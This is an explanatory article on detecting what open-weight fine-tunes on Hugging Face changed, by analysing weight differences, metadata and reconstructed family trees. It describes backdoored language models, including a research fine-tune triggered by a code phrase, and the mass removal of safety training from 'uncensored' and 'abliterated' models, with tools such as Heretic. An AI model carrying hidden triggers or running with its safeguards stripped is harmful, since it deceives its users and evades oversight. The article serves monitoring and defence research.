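# Monitoring Open-Weight Fine-Tunes by Interpreting Their Weight Differences

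## Base models, fine-tunes and weight differences

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine what the model does with any piece of text. Its developer sets their values through training. When a company such as Meta or Alibaba publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, train it a little further on their own data, and upload the result to Hugging Face, the main public repository for such files. The original is the base model, and the further-trained version is a fine-tune. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of one base model, Llama-2 7B, as of July 2025.

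People who upload fine-tunes often keep the training data private and may say little about the purpose of the training. But the weights of both the fine-tune and its base model are public, so anyone can subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tune's to get the weight difference. Monitoring fine-tunes with this method means trying to work out from the difference what the extra training added to the model, ideally without running it.

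### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Before text enters a model, software cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying a vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get a new vector $Wx$. In a mid-sized model, such a matrix commonly has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights, and the model contains hundreds of matrices of that size or larger.

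Fine-tuning continues training from where the developer stopped. The model processes new examples, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired output more probable. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the weight difference contains as many numbers as the model itself, which is 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. Storing ten full fine-tunes of GPT-3 therefore requires storing ten complete models.

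That cost led Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, to a cheaper scheme, which has since become very common. (The name stands for low-rank adaptation.) The base matrix $W_0$ stays as it is. Training adjusts only two thin matrices beside it: $A$, with $r$ rows and 4,096 columns, and $B$, with 4,096 rows and $r$ columns. The layer's output becomes

$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

The product $BA$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but it takes only $r \times (4096 + 4096)$ numbers to specify. With $r = 16$, that is 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 of the matrix it modifies. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing at the first step of training. On GPT-3, with $r = 4$ and adapters on only two kinds of matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

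A LoRA adapter is already a weight difference in compressed form, up to a constant scaling factor that the software applies to $BA$. Some uploaders publish only the adapter. Others add $BA$ to $W_0$ and publish the sum, because the merged model runs as fast as the base. The merged file has the same size and format as a full fine-tune, but subtracting the base recovers $BA$, up to rounding.

### The difference and its main directions

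For each matrix in the model, the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tune}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

Now give the two versions of a layer the same input $a$. Their outputs differ by

$$W_{\text{fine-tune}}\,a - W_{\text{base}}\,a = \Delta W a,$$

so $\Delta W$ contains everything that fine-tuning did to that multiplication. The identity is exact, but only for one layer and one shared input. In the running model the earlier layers have changed as well, and the vector that reaches layer 20 of the fine-tune is already a little different from the one that reaches layer 20 of the base. Adding up the effects of all the $\Delta W$s on a finished answer is much harder than writing down any one of them.

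Sixteen million numbers are no use to a human reader, so the next step is to find the few patterns that account for most of them. The standard tool is singular value decomposition, and a layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show it. Suppose the base matrix passes its input through untouched and fine-tuning changes the first column:

$$W_{\text{base}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{fine-tune}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\4&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

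An input $(x_1, x_2)$ gives $\Delta W x = (3x_1, 4x_1)$. Whatever the input, the change lies along one line, the one through $(3, 4)$. That vector has length 5, so we can write

$$\Delta W = 5\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Reading from right to left, we measure how strongly the input matches the pattern $(1, 0)$, multiply by 5, and move the output that far along the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The input $(2, 7)$ shifts the output by $(6, 8)$. The input $(0, 7)$ doesn't shift it, because inputs along the second coordinate don't match the pattern.

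Every matrix breaks up in this way, generally into several pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{T}.$$

Each $v_i$ is an input pattern, each $u_i$ is the direction in which the output moves when that pattern is present (a singular direction), and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. By convention, the strongest piece comes first. The number of pieces with non-zero strength is the rank of the matrix. An adapter with $r = 16$ can have at most 16 such pieces, while full fine-tuning of the same matrix can produce up to 4,096.

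The hope is that the first few pieces hold most of what matters, and Hu and colleagues found some support for this in GPT-3. On WikiSQL, which tests how well a model turns questions into database queries, rank-1 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix reached 73.4% accuracy and rank-64 adapters reached 73.5%. The researchers also compared the directions in a rank-8 adapter with those in a rank-64 adapter for the same task. The top directions overlapped substantially and the rest did not, so they suspected that the rest was mostly noise accumulated during training. They did not expect this to hold for every task, since teaching a model a language it had never seen, for instance, might require changes across the whole matrix. These results also come only from adapters, whose rank the researchers had capped in advance, and a full fine-tune has no such cap.

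### Scoring a direction against the vocabulary

A singular direction is still a list of 4,096 numbers. One way to associate words with it relies on the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each layer of a transformer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. Researchers call the running total, which passes from the first layer to the last, the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that because the residual stream is a sum, one can split the model's final prediction into contributions from individual components.

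After the final layer, the model multiplies the total by the unembedding matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2). Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The same multiplication can be done at earlier layers. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried it on vectors from the middle of GPT-2 and often got sensible guesses at the next word. For text that broke off after "model with 175", one of the intermediate guesses was "million". nostalgebraist called this method the logit lens, and warned that it shows only part of what the vectors hold and that the results from early layers can be nonsense.

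A singular direction of a matrix that writes to the residual stream is a vector in the same space as the stream, so the unembedding matrix can convert it into a ranked list of tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) traces this combination of decomposition and unembedding to Millidge and Black in 2022, who applied it to the weights of ordinary models. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) scored weight changes from fine-tuning against the vocabulary, without the decomposition. They trained the top three layers of a small GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then subtracted the old weights from the new. Words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence" came up frequently. The method worked for most kinds of matrix but failed for the two that write directly to the residual stream,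 where one would expect it to work best.

### Backdoors

Weight differences are most attractive to a monitor when the concern is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan describe the typical malicious version, in which an attacker trains the model so that a certain string in the prompt overrides its safety training and makes it produce harmful output. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) built harmless backdoors for research. One of their fine-tunes brings up the NBA, the American basketball league, if the user's message opens with "Your SEP code is 432" and some further digits. If the message then asks whether language models are smart, the model compares them to star players on a team. With the code 123456, or with no code, it gives the usual bland answer.

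Someone who doesn't know the phrase could ask that model thousands of questions and see nothing wrong. The same can happen in the two-by-two example. If a tester only tries inputs of the form $(0, x_2)$, the base and the fine-tune will give the same outputs, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the models are identical. But the 3 and the 4 are in $\Delta W$ regardless of which inputs the tester tries.

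### Where the idea comes from

When a colleague edits a program, programmers usually read only the diff, a listing of the lines that changed. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) suggest reviewing the safety of AI models the same way, by concentrating on what has changed since a version already in use. They credit the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah, which set out the problem in 2018. The phrase "model diffing" appeared in public in November 2019, in Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, where it meant systematically comparing models at the level of "high-level concepts and abstractions", for example to follow how a model develops during training.

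The short note *A paradigm of Git for models, and interpretable model diffs* compares models to code managed with the version-control program Git. It treats a fine-tune as a fork of the base model, an adapter as a diff, and a model that combines two fine-tunes as a merge. The comparison breaks down because programmers can read a changed line of code, but they can't tell what it means when a weight goes from 0.0131 to 0.0127. Goel and colleagues start from this difficulty.

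Early evidence suggested, though, that weight differences have usable structure. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) treated the whole weight difference as one long vector, which they called a task vector, and showed that it could be added to or subtracted from a model's weights. In their most telling experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, after which 57% of its output was toxic, against 4.8% for the base model. When they subtracted a scaled version of the weight difference from the base model, toxic output fell to 0.8%. The model's ability to predict ordinary text barely suffered (its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 16.4 to 16.9). A random vector of the same size left both figures unchanged, so the effect came from the particular direction of the change, not just from disturbing the weights.

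Adding differences also worked. With image classifiers, adding the differences for two tasks to one base model gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. With all eight tasks added, the best model kept 91.2%. This is probably because the differences hardly interfere with each other. Those for different tasks were close to perpendicular, and the largest exceptions were between similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. Ilharco and colleagues also tried 427 candidate models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face, none of them made for this purpose. Adding the best-matching differences to their own text classifiers raised average accuracy only slightly, from 78.1% to 78.6%.

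These results are partly encouraging for a monitor, because they establish that a weight difference encodes a behaviour in a form that survives being scaled, reversed and mixed with other differences. In the toxicity experiment, however, the researchers already knew what the difference contained, because they had chosen the training data. A monitor starts with an unlabelled difference and has to describe what it contains.

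### Why a difference may be easier to understand than a model

Subtraction removes whatever the two models have in common. A base model's weights encode grammar, geography, programming languages and much else, and an analyst looking for one planted behaviour in a complete model has to find it among all of that. Lindsey and colleagues hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves most of the model as it was. Hu and colleagues' measurements of one matrix from the middle of GPT-3 are consistent with this. The matrix had a size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of 61.95, and the rank-4 update to it had a size of 6.91.

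Working from weights also helps when data is scarce, because the analyst has the full weight difference from the start. Most interpretability methods study activations, the vectors that a model computes while it processes text, so they can find only what that text elicits. An analyst who has never seen the trigger has no activations that show the backdoor.

Hu and colleagues measured how strongly the same GPT-3 matrix, before fine-tuning, acted along the update's directions, and got 0.32, compared with 0.02 for random directions. Fine-tuning had amplified, about twentyfold, something faintly present in the base model. If fine-tuning usually works this way, the weight difference mainly shows which of the base model's abilities were strengthened, and identifying those abilities requires the base model too. The changes may also be hard to interpret. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by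 Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, compared the activations of pairs of models and found that features belonging to only one model of the pair tended to respond to several unrelated things at once.

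## What Hugging Face records about its fine-tunes

Subtracting a base model's weights from a fine-tune's requires finding the fine-tune and knowing which base model it came from. Hugging Face keeps records that help with both, but it relies on uploaders to fill in most of them.

Hugging Face held 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The figure comes from a security researcher who scanned all of them for malware. In September, the chipmaker NVIDIA put the total at "more than 3 million". A repository is a folder of files with its own web page. The number of distinct models is lower because many repositories contain copies of a model that someone else has already uploaded.

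The most detailed description of this population dates from 2025, when it was a little over half its present size. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of all 1.86 million models then on the platform, including upload dates, download counts, licences, languages and the text of the model cards. The collection took up about 10 gigabytes, or 500 megabytes without the cards. Model weights take up far more space. According to Faisal, the 226,310 repositories that use GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, alone hold 2.56 petabytes, roughly 250,000 times as much as the full collection of records. Tracking models by label is appealing in large part because a laptop can search every label on Hugging Face.

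### Family trees

An uploader who fine-tunes a model can give it a tag that begins `base_model:finetune:` and ends with the name of the parent. Uploaders can declare adapters, quantised copies and merges too. Laufer and colleagues drew an arrow from each named parent to each model that named it, and the arrows joined up into family trees. (A merged model has two or more parents, so strictly speaking a graph that contains merges isn't a tree.)

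One fairly small family tree starts from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 147 models. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies name Granite 3.1 as their direct parent. Sixteen of these eighteen models have no descendants. All later generations descend from the other two, which are both fine-tunes, and one of them has far more descendants than the other. The tree was five generations deep when the researchers took their snapshot.

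Some lineages go much deeper, to nearly 40 generations, though many trees are broad and shallow. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) analysed more than 314,000 models and found that depth varies by field. Over 96% of computer-vision models were one step below a base model, compared with 55% of language models. Over 5% of the language models were at least five steps down.

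For a model four steps below IBM's Granite 3.1, subtracting Granite's weights gives the sum of four rounds of changes, perhaps made by four different people. Subtracting the immediate parent's weights isolates the last round. A merged model has no single parent to subtract, and Horwitz and colleagues found that merging is about 35 times as common among language models as among vision models.

Laufer and colleagues also asked how closely relatives resemble each other. They compared the text of the records here, not the weights. Each record became a vector $v$ with one entry per term, and the entry was large if the term was frequent in that record and rare in the others. The similarity of records $i$ and $j$ was then the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

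$$\frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}.$$

Members of one family were considerably more alike than random pairs, but two fine-tunes of the same parent also resembled each other more, on average, than either resembled the parent. This implies that fine-tuners tend to make the same changes to the parent's record. If each fine-tuner copied the record and changed a few entries at random, two siblings would differ by two sets of changes and each would differ from the parent by only one, so siblings would resemble each other less than they resembled the parent. One common change is to the list of languages. Large base models usually list many, while their fine-tunes list one or a handful, most often English.

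Siblings give a monitor a convenient set of reference fine-tunes, which show what a normal weight difference looks like for a given base model. However, the study doesn't establish that siblings have similar weights, since two people can enter the same metadata and train on completely different data.

Licences also change in a consistent direction, mostly from restrictive to looser. In 320,065 parent–child pairs, Laufer and colleagues found a different licence on the child in 14.98% of cases, or about 48,000. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibits some uses, including sexual chatbots. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such terms. The researchers could arrange the 20 most common licences in an order that 84% of all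 changes followed, whereas random changes would follow any given order only about half the time.

They read this as a sign that the pull towards openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement. The finding also gives a rough test of how reliable the labels are. Someone who fine-tunes a Gemma model can't normally release other people from Google's terms, so at least some of those 48,000 licence tags are probably wrong. An outsider can check a licence tag against the parent's without opening either model, but has nothing comparable for checking a statement such as "trained on medical questions".

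### How many models have a card or a named parent

The longest part of the record is the model card, which is supposed to explain what a model does, how its makers trained it and what its limits are. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67.04% of models. Horwitz and colleagues, writing in the same year, say in one part of their paper that over 50% of models have no card, and in another that over 60% have none.

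The platform's growth can't explain the discrepancy between these numbers. Hugging Face had a little over 1.5 million models when Horwitz and colleagues were writing. If more than half of them lacked a card, at most about 750,000 had one. The platform had gained some 360,000 models by the time of Laufer and colleagues' snapshot, so even if every new model came with a card, the total with cards would be about 1.1 million. Laufer and colleagues counted 1,247,149. Unless uploaders added cards to well over 100,000 older models, the two groups must have been counting different things.

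The most likely reason the figures differ is that the studies define a card differently. Laufer and colleagues seem to have counted any text as a card, since the shortest in their data is 11 characters long. Leaving out blank templates and one-line cards would add many more models to the undocumented group. The higher of the two figures from Horwitz and colleagues is also based on their earlier papers, so it may describe the platform at an earlier date.

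The disagreement matters less for monitoring than it seems to, because an 11-character card is no more useful than a missing one. The median card has about 238 words. When a parent model and its child both have cards, the child's is on average about half as long, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have a card containing "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", probably because the fine-tuning software wrote it. Such a card may list training settings accurately without explaining what the uploader was trying to achieve.

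Fewer models have parent tags than cards. According to Horwitz and colleagues, fewer than 30% of models have a parent listed. Some of the rest have no parent because they were trained from scratch, but the records don't show how many. The two gaps also overlap. Laufer and colleagues found that nearly every model with a known relative has some sort of card, and that missing cards are far more common among models with no known relatives.

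A correct parent tag can point to a model that is no longer on Hugging Face. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of the 33,870 models that others name as their source were missing from the platform. One was a popular version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 3,038 models still pointed to it. Losing a base model is a bigger problem than losing a model card's description, because an analyst can't compute the weight difference without the base weights unless someone has kept a copy.

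Horwitz and colleagues tried to fill the gaps by guessing. They took groups of sibling models with no descendants and assigned each unlabelled model the most common value in its group. This predicted the licence correctly 85% of the time, compared with 49% for guessing the most common licence overall. For the kind of derivative (fine-tune, adapter and so on), the figures were 80% and 61%. These results are good for a search engine but less useful for monitoring, because the method treats every model as typical of its siblings and so would miss the atypical ones, which are the ones a monitor needs to find.

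Hugging Face could also require better documentation, but Horwitz and colleagues doubt that this would work. They compare it to documenting code, which few people do even though everybody recommends it. They also note that a new rule would not help with models already on the platform. When they wrote, users were adding more than 100,000 models every month.

### Models with their safety training removed

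Labels are much more useful when uploaders want people to find their models. The companies that release the major open-weight models typically train them to refuse harmful requests. Other people undo that training and upload the result, often with "uncensored", "abliterated" or "heretic" in its name or tags. Users search for those words to find such models, so uploaders have good reason to include them.

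10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) shows how many uncensored models can be found using these labels. The security firm searched Hugging Face for 43 telling keywords and 12 that were more ambiguous, including Chinese and Japanese equivalents. It also went through everything that 15 known prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidate repositories. The firm then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them and discard 30% as false positives, which left 12,360 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. These comprised 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed redistributions (mostly quantised copies of existing uncensored models), 547 merges and 178 datasets.

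Because every repository has a date and an owner, the firm could also track uploads over time. Before November 2025, uploaders produced about 89 originals a month. Then a free tool called Heretic reduced the job to a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. The number of accounts with at least one original rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Of these accounts, 61% published only one model.

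The copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the 8,164 redistributions: mradermacher (2,905), Triangle104 (936) and RichardErkhov (364). RichardErkhov's owner claims to belong to "Team mradermacher", so the three are not entirely independent. They also don't all set out to spread uncensored models. RichardErkhov has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, some of which happen to be uncensored. mradermacher takes requests from the public and had about 3,000 discussions on its request page.

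Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average. Other people have made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from one producer, huihui-ai, or more than nine each, while the remaining originals average about two. 10a Labs concludes that removing an original does little to reduce its availability, because the copies are in other accounts, in other formats and often on other sites. Developers building applications on these models mostly don't go to Hugging Face directly. Of 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub, 43% mention Ollama, a separate catalogue of models that people can run on their own computers, and 14% mention a direct download from Hugging Face.

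The Triangle104 account provides a partial test of this. After 10a Labs finished collecting data, the account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face, but the firm reports that copies remain elsewhere. In a smaller case from November 2026, Hugging Face disabled five repositories that contained malware, and a copy of one was still live on Ollama when Faisal wrote about them.

An earlier survey by Sokhansanj (2025), *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 uncensored models on Hugging Face. 10a Labs, which summarises that survey, found fewer than half as many originals six months later. Sokhansanj must have used a wider definition or included copies, because at 89 a month 10a Labs' method would have found only about 2,000 originals by the autumn of 2025. Lin and colleagues (2025) found about 11,000 models by starting from a small set of known examples and following the links between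 repositories. These totals are of the same order, but none is a reliable count of distinct models. Sokhansanj and 10a Labs both found that a small share of producers made many of the models. The top 5% of Sokhansanj's producers accounted for 60% of the models, and 22 of 10a Labs' 1,055 producers accounted for 31% of the originals.

Sokhansanj also tested the models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so models labeled "uncensored" still refused about one in four. The label is evidence of what the uploader was trying to do, but much weaker evidence of what the model will do.

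10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement. It measured neither precision, the share of flagged repositories that belonged in the collection, nor recall, the share of all such models that the search caught. Low precision would be fairly easy to detect by reading a few hundred of the flagged pages. Low recall is harder to detect. If someone removes a model's safety training and uploads it from a new account as "my-llama-test-3", a keyword search won't find it, and nobody knows how many such models there are.

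### What Hugging Face prohibits, and what it removes

Hugging Face's own rules also rely on labels. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy of the platform's terms, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. The company can remove content and suspend accounts, and in a passage ConductAtlas quotes, it reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning develops. Hugging Face has a `not-for-all-audiences` tag for content that is permitted but unsuitable for some visitors, which puts a warning in front of the page that visitors can click through.

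These rules are hard to apply to a model without safety training, which will write either malware or a poem on request. Whether anyone *designed* it for attacks depends on the uploader's intent, and the best available evidence of that is usually the model's name and model card.

The journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" were on the platform in July 2026. 10a Labs had already found about twice as many by March, using a wider search that included copies. In early October, Hugging Face took down "penclaw-GLM-5.3-abliterated-for-offensive-cyber", a derivative of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 uploaded by a user called Audnai. Another of Audnai's uploads, "penclaw-GLM-5.3-abliterated", was still there in November, although users had to accept conditions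 before downloading it. Audnai claims that this model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

The most obvious difference between those two uploads is the last part of their names. If the name decided which one was removed, an uploader can comply with the policy by choosing a milder name. But Hugging Face isn't consistent about names either. Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 derivative still up, from an account called dealignai. Its page described it as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it on writing working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what a person types). Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left others.

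Hugging Face's response was similarly uneven in an earlier case. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company removed some, but not all, of the models whose addresses the publication had sent it. The rules may have contributed to this. The policy bans sexual content made without the subject's explicit consent, but 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* points out that it doesn't explicitly forbid a model that recreates a real person's likeness. Such a model produces sexual images only if a user asks for them. As with the hacking models, the policy prohibits a purpose or use rather than the file that the platform hosts.

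People who make or defend uncensored models approve of this. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing the safeguards only "turns a model into an answering machine". According to 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, Weidmann also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about free distribution but agrees that these models help professionals who investigate vulnerabilities. Testing a company's defences requires writing attack code, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks is little help with that.

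Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told reporters that the possible benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release. Woodward accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks that offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed is different. The risk has also grown as the underlying models have become more capable. In September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write a working exploit for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers behind abliteration, says he is torn and would like people to be able to customise models without removing nearly all of the safeguards.

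There is little evidence on actual use. 10a Labs classified those 1,643 GitHub applications and found that 25% were explicitly malicious by design, such as malware generators and fraud tools. The firm called the other 75% ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. This gives the defenders some support, but the classification covers what developers built and is only weak evidence of how people used it. A label on the underlying model wouldn't have separated the two groups, since the same model can power both a penetration tester's assistant and a malware generator.

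In September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face, which sets these rules, for about $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the sale was expected to close in the first half of 2027, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that this was still the target. NVIDIA has promised to keep the platform open to models from every developer, and says its engineers can help improve safety and model evaluation there. It has not said whether that would include checking what fine-tunes contain.

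### Undeclared changes, false descriptions and unknown parents

People who remove safety training usually want others to know about it, but someone who plants a backdoor wants to hide it and can do so without lying. The model's page can name the correct parent and licence, accurately describe the customer-service data that made up 99% of the training, and leave out the rest. A keyword search would not find Goel and colleagues' fine-tune that brings up basketball when a message opens with a certain code. Even among the originals in 10a Labs' collection, whose makers were mostly advertising what they had done, 21% had no record of which technique was used.

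Outright false descriptions are common enough that news outlets report on them. Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026) describes a wave of uploads that posed as Qwen2, a language model from Alibaba. One of the most popular contained no neural network, only code that benefited the attacker. A few weeks later, the security company JFrog found a supposed fine-tune named "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" whose files were a program for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) adds that five hours later the same account uploaded another model that had no weights, and that Hugging Face's page displayed no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day.

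Fakes like these can be caught without studying the weights, because anyone who tries to subtract the base model will find that there is nothing to subtract it from. Faisal also describes malware in five repositories, the only ones found by a scan of all 3.27 million, with 2,428 downloads between them. Two of the five offered "uncensored" models whose files had a Windows program after the last block of weights. A weight difference wouldn't show such a program, because it isn't part of any matrix, but an ordinary malware scan can find it. Malware scanners check files for harmful programs and instructions, so they would miss a backdoor in the weights, which is a set of slightly different numbers in a normal model file.

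The remaining case is a real fine-tune in a clean file with a false or incomplete description. A weight difference could supply information missing from the labels, provided that the analyst has the right base model. Over 70% of models have no parent listed. Laufer and colleagues' trees contain only the relationships that uploaders declared, and 10a Labs couldn't identify the base model for 6.3% of its repositories, mostly copies of models with invented names. A parent tag can also be false, and subtracting the wrong model gives a difference that mixes the fine-tuner's changes with the differences between the two base models. When the tag is missing or doubtful, the analyst has to identify the parent from the weights.

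## Finding which base model a fine-tune came from

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights so little that its base model is usually easy to recognise. One test is to treat each model's weights as one long vector and take the cosine of the angle between two of these vectors. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.9998 between Llama-2 7B and its fine-tune Nous-Hermes. Models of identical shape that started training from different random weights score close to zero. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B, for example, scored 0.003 against an unrelated model.

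Finding a fine-tune's model family is easier than telling its parent from its grandparent or sibling. The weight difference depends on which of these models the analyst subtracts.

### Rebuilding a family tree from weights

Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, rebuild whole family trees without reading any labels. Their method, MoTHer, relies on two regularities in the weights. One is that close relatives have similar weights. For models $u$ and $v$ with $L$ layers, the distance is

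$$d(u,v)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lVert u_l-v_l\rVert .$$

In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models. This may be because weight differences for different tasks are close to perpendicular, as Ilharco and colleagues found. If every fine-tune moves the weights by 1 in a new perpendicular direction, a parent and child are 1 apart, while two siblings, or a grandparent and grandchild, are $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ apart. A model's nearest neighbour is then its parent or its child.

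For LoRA fine-tunes, the rank of the weight difference is a sharper measure than ordinary distance. A rank-8 fine-tune differs from its base by a matrix of rank 8 at most, but two rank-8 fine-tunes of the same base can differ by a matrix of rank 16. When the researchers used ordinary distance on a set of LoRA models with varying ranks, accuracy fell from 100% to 78%.

Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which of two models came first. For that, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

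$$k(u)=\sum_{l}\frac{E\left[(u_l-\mu_l)^4\right]}{\left(E\left[(u_l-\mu_l)^2\right]\right)^2},$$

where $\mu_l$ is the average weight in layer $l$. A layer whose weights follow a bell curve contributes 3, and one with more outliers contributes more. The researchers found that this score rises while a model trains on broad data and falls while it trains on a narrow task. Between a base model and its fine-tune, the one with the higher score is probably the base. The rule reverses if the later model had more broad training, so someone has to tell the algorithm which kind of training each model received.

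MoTHer first clusters the models by distance to separate the families. Within each family, it scores every possible arrow from one model to another. The score is the distance between the two models, plus a fixed penalty if the arrow points the wrong way according to kurtosis. A standard algorithm then finds the tree with the lowest total score.

Suppose A and B are 1 apart, B and C are 1 apart, and A and C are 1.4 apart. Kurtosis is highest for A and lowest for C, and the penalty is 0.3. The algorithm picks the chain A→B→C because it has the lowest total, 2.0. Making B the parent of both others gives 2.3, because the arrow from B to A incurs the penalty, and making A the parent of both gives 2.4.

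The main tests used image classifiers, in groups of 105 models from five unrelated base models with the same architecture. Given the number of families, the clustering step put every model in the right one. MoTHer then found the correct parent for 96% to 100% of LoRA models and 94% of full fine-tunes. Its accuracy was about 90% on trees that mixed the two kinds and 79% on a deeper tree of 121 models.

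MoTHer also recovered three of the four parent-child links among five public versions of Stable Diffusion whose history is documented. It identified version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3, when the two are siblings.

### The Model Atlas

MoTHer did much worse on a larger sample of public models. In their 2025 Model Atlas proposal, Horwitz and colleagues tested it on three model families from Hugging Face. They also tested a new method and a crude baseline that picks the model with the most known children as the parent of every model.

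| Share of links recovered | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoTHer | 32.8% | 19.3% | 50.5% |
| Same parent for every model | 15.0% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
| New Atlas rules | 78.9% | 80.4% | 85.1% |

On the Llama family, MoTHer did worse than the crude baseline. Real repositories contain patterns that the laboratory trees lacked. People upload exact duplicates of popular models, and a duplicate is as close to every descendant as the original is. People also fine-tune one parent many times with slightly different settings, which can leave siblings closer to each other than to the parent. Others upload a series of snapshots from a single training run, each of which should link to the previous one.

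The new rules exclude duplicates and quantised copies as parents, because 99.41% of the quantised models with documented relations have no descendants. The algorithm now infers the direction of descent from upload dates instead of kurtosis, since parents were uploaded first in 99.73% of documented pairs. When models with similar weights were also uploaded close together in time, the algorithm treats them as snapshots and links them in a chain. Otherwise it links each model to the oldest of those with similar weights.

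The rule about quantised copies mattered most for the Llama family, where accuracy fell from 80.4% to 36.6% without it. Dropping the rule about dates lowered accuracy by at most about four points in any family. The researchers took the correct answers from uploaders' own tags, so some of the errors may be mistakes in the tags. Before testing, they also thinned out parent models with many children that had no children of their own. Even so, the method gets about one parent in five wrong, so it is not yet safe to use without a second check.

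The Atlas is a directed graph. Each node is a model, and each arrow is a transformation of a model's weights, such as fine-tuning, quantisation or merging. Nodes can include information such as licences and test scores, and arrows can include training details. Much of this information is missing for real models, and the proposal is to estimate it from neighbours in the graph.

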